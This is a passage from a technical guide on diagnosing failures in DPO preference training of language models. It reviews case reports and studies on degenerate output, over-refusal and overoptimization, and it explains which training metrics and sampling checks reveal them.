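| TuluDPO | 50.9 | 70.2 |
| UltraMix (filtered from all five) | 52.0 | 72.8 |

Three of the five original datasets made SmolLM3 worse on average, although all five had improved the Llama and Qwen models. The researchers did not tune the settings for each dataset, so better settings might have prevented some of these declines. But the same settings produced gains of more than four points with TuluDPO and more than five with UltraMix, so they were not too aggressive in general.

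*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that conventional settings did not prevent. The video platform Bilibili trained its 1.9-billion-parameter chat model with DPO for one epoch, using β = 0.1 and a tenth of the SFT learning rate. When the developers used human-written refusals as the chosen answers for unsafe requests, the model refused too often and lost earlier skills. They traced this to wording to which the SFT model assigned very low probability. They then used a system prompt to make the SFT model write its own refusals, and used those as the chosen answers instead. According to the report, the model learned to refuse unsafe requests without either side effect, though the report gives no refusal rates for the two versions.

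## Which measurements warn of a failure during training

A model can do extremely well in DPO training and still fail in use. BramVanroy (2024), a Hugging Face user, asked for help with a Mistral-based model trained for one epoch at β = 0.01 on answers from GPT-4 Turbo paired with answers from a weaker model. The validation loss fell to 0.013 and accuracy reached 99.5%, but the model often wrote one or two sensible tokens and then repeated `/*****/`.

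A loss of 0.013 corresponds to a margin of about 4.3. At β = 0.01, the log-probabilities of the two answers in a typical pair had therefore moved about 430 nats apart. The log was accurate, but it did not include any text generated by the model.

### Ruling out simpler causes

A developer whose preference-trained model writes nonsense should rule out errors in the data and prompt format before blaming the algorithm. The quickest test is to run the same prompts through the SFT model with the same generation code. If that model also writes nonsense, preference training can't be the cause.

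Converting a few processed training examples back into text and reading them also helps. Hugging Face notes that TRL applies the model's chat template, the fixed layout of markers around each message, when a dataset is stored as conversations. A developer who trains on plain text and then uses the model in a chat interface may therefore have trained it on a different format from the one it receives in use. Reading the examples can also reveal stray markup and answers cut off by a length limit.

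A mismatch between training and use can lower performance without producing gibberish. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent. Tang trained the first version without the planning instructions that the agent received in use, and its average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Tang trained a later version with the instructions, and its reward rose from 0.338 to 0.355, but Tang also filtered out mislabelled pairs and didn't test the two changes separately.

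Sometimes the cause is too little training. In *DPO performed on the provided code-lab leads to gibberish result*, a forum thread about a course exercise, a reply pointed out that the notebook trained a 135-million-parameter model on 100 examples. The results in the lecture came from a 500-million-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples.

None of this establishes what went wrong in BramVanroy's case. One person who replied suspected that badly parsed text had ended up in the chosen answers. That is less likely now, because Li and colleagues later trained a Mistral-7B model on unrelated driving data and it collapsed onto exactly the same string. Most of the tokens that came to dominate in their driving runs never occurred in the training text. The string therefore probably has more to do with Mistral's vocabulary than with the dataset. But Li and colleagues used a different loss, and their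 ordinary DPO runs did not collapse, even at a much lower β.

Other replies gave conflicting advice about β. One person recommended a stronger KL penalty, which in DPO means a larger β, while another had seen similar behaviour in Mistral when β was above 0.5. BramVanroy cut the learning rate to a fifth, removed part of the data and shortened the maximum length, all in one run. This seemed to work until the asterisks returned on some prompts. Running the same model and settings on a public preference dataset, as was also suggested, would have been more informative because it changes only the data.

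Reward plots can also mislead. In a second thread, *DPOConfig*, Kathi saw the reward plots improve with APO-zero while the answers became repetitive and random. Kathi also trained models with TRL's SFT loss at several values of β. The chosen reward was higher at larger β, but the answers hardly changed. This is expected because the SFT loss doesn't contain β, but TRL still multiplies the logged reward by it. If training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 20 nats, the plot shows a reward of 2 at β = 0.1 and 10 at β = 0.5 for the same model. Rewards from runs with different β are comparable only after each is divided by its β.

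### Loss, accuracy and margin

A falling loss shows that training is working on its own terms, but the model may still rank many pairs incorrectly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* gives the exact condition. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ nats, the policy favours the chosen answer only when the pair's loss is below

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

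At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.47 for a deficit of 5 nats, 0.13 for 20 nats and 0.007 for 50 nats. The average loss doesn't show how many pairs have passed their own threshold.

Few measurements warn of a failure during training. For example, in one experiment that used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, the validation loss reached its lowest point before DPO had corrected even 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. The loss fell mostly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

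Several widely used models also rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets after DPO or RLHF training. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% correctly by total log-probability and 54% by average log-probability per token, although perfect training on the true preferences would typically have raised its accuracy to about 98%. People still found these models useful, so a low score isn't a sign of failure. TRL's accuracy column can be far higher for the same model because it measures change relative to the reference model.

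High ranking accuracy doesn't rule out a failure either. The same study compared Pythia's ranking accuracy with its win rate on 500 prompts, as judged by GPT-4. Both rose early in training, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, which supports Barla and colleagues' warning against using validation loss to decide when to stop training.

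Li and colleagues found the same conflict when they compared 17 Llama-2-7B runs on UltraFeedback. Runs that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to produce answers that an outside reward model scored above the base model's less often. The Spearman correlation, which is -1 when two orderings are exact opposites, was -0.78 with this reward model and -0.79 with a second one.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs used different losses. Three runs with DPO and two with a strong NLL term form a separate group, with accuracies of 63 or 64% and preference rates of 64 to 68%. For the other twelve runs, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about -0.45, which could be due to chance. Much of the result therefore reflects the difference between DPO-like runs and more aggressive ones.

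Comparisons that change only the length of training are more informative. The table includes two runs from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, which were not among the 17.

| Run | Training budget | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 63% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 3× | 64% | 66% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B, all parameters trained | 1× | 70% | 10% |
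| SimPO, Llama-2-7B, all parameters trained | 3× | 76% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1× | 67% | 63% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3× | 75% | 34% |

In the last two rows, accuracy rose by 8 points while the preference rate fell by 29. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy would have picked the worse model. Some researchers still select checkpoints this way. For example, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the share of validation pairs with a positive margin as its main criterion.

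The size of the margin is no better as a stopping signal. In Li and colleagues' longest runs, one token began to take over at a margin of 13 to 27 nats per token in OLMo-3 but 44 to 59 in OLMo-2. Even within Llama-2, at a margin of 12 to 16 nats, a single token had received 42 to 51% of the lost probability in runs without offset control and 8 to 20% in runs with it.

### Whether the chosen answers are still likely

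Tang tested 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length on a benchmark of customer-service tasks and found the chosen reward the most useful of the logged metrics. The paper gives details for three of the combinations.

| β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | best average reward |
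| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | -0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | -1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

The worst model had the largest margin and the highest accuracy, but its chosen reward was clearly negative. The evidence comes from one model and 161 preference pairs. The failed runs also trained for longer, so any measure of drift might have worked as well.

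The rule that a negative chosen reward warns of failure also fails elsewhere. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiments, Gemma refused more unsafe requests after training on filtered pairs, even though the log-probability of its chosen answers fell by 46 nats. Kathi's APO-zero run produced poor answers even though the chosen reward rose. A negative chosen reward was probably a better warning for Tang because the chosen answers were actions from the agent's own successful attempts, often with few acceptable alternatives.

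Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for how probable the chosen answers should be for a model to perform best. They trained two Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and used a reward model to compare their answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models. The best checkpoints usually gave the chosen answers a middling log-probability. Models that gave them a higher probability did better on two sets of factual questions, while models that gave them a somewhat lower one wrote more varied text and often did better on open-ended prompts.

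Chosen log-probability did not predict verbosity. Its correlation with answer length was -0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one, and neither was statistically significant.

### Entropy and the ten most likely tokens

Shi and colleagues propose two signs that the probability of chosen responses has fallen too far. The first is a reversal in entropy over the ten most likely next tokens, a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them. With DPO and IPO, entropy rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win rate.

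A case with two tokens shows why the direction of entropy can reverse. If the chosen answer's token has a probability of 80% and the alternative has 20%, the entropy is 0.72 bits. As the chosen token loses probability, entropy rises to 1 bit when the two are equal, then falls to 0.29 bits when the chosen token has 5%. An entropy of 0.72 bits can therefore occur before or after the alternative overtakes the chosen token, so a single reading is hard to interpret without the trend.

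With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising even as the answers got worse, so the warning was the second sign, a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens. The model was then more likely to pick an unsuitable token, which Shi and colleagues warn can make it switch languages mid-answer.

These signs fit the data from two related models, but Shi and colleagues don't report a threshold or a false-alarm rate. They suggest, but didn't test, stopping automatically when entropy drops too far. TRL's entropy column differs slightly from their measure because it covers the whole vocabulary, and TRL has no column for the ten most likely tokens.

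The result also depends on which ten tokens one counts. Once a model has collapsed onto "textt", its own ten most likely tokens hold nearly all the probability, so Shi and colleagues' second sign would look healthy. Li and colleagues instead measured the share of the lost probability that went to the base model's ten most likely tokens. Across their 17 runs, this share correlated at +0.74 with the first reward model's preference and at +0.87 with the second's. The five DPO-like runs contribute heavily to these correlations too.

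### KL divergence and the offset

KL divergence is a better guide to overoptimization than the loss value, since quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew in Rafailov and colleagues' runs. The KL divergence at which quality peaks depends on the model and the loss function, so no single limit works for all runs.

von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide to monitoring, calls KL divergence perhaps the most important diagnostic and provides code with a default warning level of 0.5. That code looks for KL columns in the log, and TRL's DPO trainer doesn't record any. Measuring KL divergence in a DPO run therefore requires separate sampling from the policy.

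Average KL divergence can also hide damage to a small group of prompts. If the KL divergence is 50 nats on the 1% of prompts that are unsafe and zero on the others, the average is only 0.5 nats. Measuring KL divergence separately for each type of prompt would show the change.

The offset, the shift in hidden embeddings that caused collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments, may give an earlier warning. Every 50 training steps, they listed the eight tokens whose logits the offset raised most. In seven of nine collapsing models, the token that eventually took over was on the list before it did so, in one case 1,200 steps before.

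Li and colleagues read this signal only from completed runs, when they already knew which token to look for. During training, the list always contains eight tokens, even in a healthy model. The length of the offset isn't decisive either, since it was 114 in a SimPO run in which no token took over and 84 in a run that collapsed. The dose, which compares the offset's effect with the original model's preferences, is more specific. But Llama-3.2-3B passed a dose of one without collapsing, so a high dose doesn't prove failure, though it is a reason to sample from the model immediately.

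### What sampled answers can and can't reveal

Sampling answers from each checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts and comparing them with the starting model's answers detects most of the failures that the logs miss, but no single statistic is enough.

Counting repeated n-grams, or sequences of *n* tokens, catches plain loops such as "textt" but can miss a collapse in which the text varies. In Li and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B run, one token had gained 88% of the lost probability, but only 18% of samples counted as degenerate. None of Gemma-2-9B's samples counted as degenerate, although 11 of the 12 saved samples cycled through forms of "crash". Counting how often the most frequent word stem appears catches this pattern. Sampling past the normal end of an answer catches repetition that begins there.

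N-gram counts also miss diffuse degradation, in which samples contain unrelated words. The starting model's log-likelihood can detect it, because the model assigns such samples a low likelihood. But log-likelihood can miss repetition, because a language model assigns a high probability to a token that has already appeared many times. If the first "textt" has a negative log-likelihood of 20 nats and each of the next 199 has 0.1, the average is only 0.2 nats per token, which looks like very fluent text. The two checks therefore work best together. A low likelihood can also reflect an intended change, such as a new answer format, so someone still has to read a few samples.

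A rise in mean answer length is a sign of verbosity, but the mean can stay level if some answers grow longer and others stop abruptly. The spread of lengths and the share of answers that hit the output limit show whether this is happening. Von Csefalvay recommends investigating a change of more than 30% in the mean or 50% in the variance. These thresholds come from experience and may be too lenient. DPO lengthened answers in all six of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, but only one model would have triggered the warning.

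Refusal rates on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look suspicious have to be read together. If both rise or both fall, the model's general tendency to refuse has probably shifted. If refusals rise only on harmful prompts, the model has become better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. These rates don't measure the quality of the answers the model does give.

Tests on held-out tasks can detect lost skills, but only in the subjects they cover. An average over one attempt per task can also rise while the model becomes able to solve a narrower range of problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 40% of attempts. After training, it always solves one and never the other. Its single-attempt average rises from 40% to 50%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in ten attempts drops from 99% to 50%.

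*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, uses reward@k to check whether DPO has stopped the model from producing good answers that later reinforcement learning might need. Reward@k extends the average reward on one attempt to k attempts. The final DPO checkpoint scored higher than its starting point at every k tested, on every group of held-out tasks, so DPO had made single answers more reliable without losing those good answers.

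In the table below, entries marked E are based on experiments comparing models or training runs, those marked P on practitioners' experience, and those marked I on inferences from how the losses and measurements work.

| Failure | Sign in the logs | Sign in samples | Check that separates it from similar failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, template or decoding error | often none (P) | nonsense, sometimes from the SFT model too (P) | run the SFT model with the same generation code and read the processed training examples (P) |
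| Harmful likelihood displacement | chosen log-probability falls while the margin grows, as in harmless cases (E) | wrong or opposite answers to training prompts (E) | see which answers gained probability (E) |
| Collapse onto one token or word | accuracy and margin stay high (E); the offset favours one token, as read from completed runs (E) | one token or forms of one word (E) | count word stems as well as n-grams (E), and sample past the end of the answer (I) |
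| Diffuse degradation | accuracy stays high (E) | unrelated words with little repetition (E) | the starting model's log-likelihood of the samples (E) |
| Milder repetition | no reliable sign (I) | more repeated n-grams (E), more answers at the output limit (E) | compare with the SFT model on the same prompts (E) |
| Verbosity | no link with chosen log-probability (E) | longer answers (E); investigate a change above 30% (P) | compare ordinary and length-controlled win rates (E) |
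| Lost refusals | loss falls as usual (E) | answers to harmful requests (E) | test plainly harmful and ambiguous requests separately (E) |
| Over-refusal | no reliable sign (I) | refusals of harmless requests (E) | test harmless prompts that look harmful, and check whether an apology leads to an answer (E) |
| Overoptimization | loss and accuracy improve while KL divergence grows (E); entropy rises, then falls (E) | judges prefer earlier checkpoints (E) | judge several checkpoints on the same prompts, corrected for length (E) |
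| Damage outside the preference data | usually none, because the logs cover only the dataset (I) | worse answers in particular subjects (E) | test each subject before and after every training stage (I), with several attempts per task (I) |
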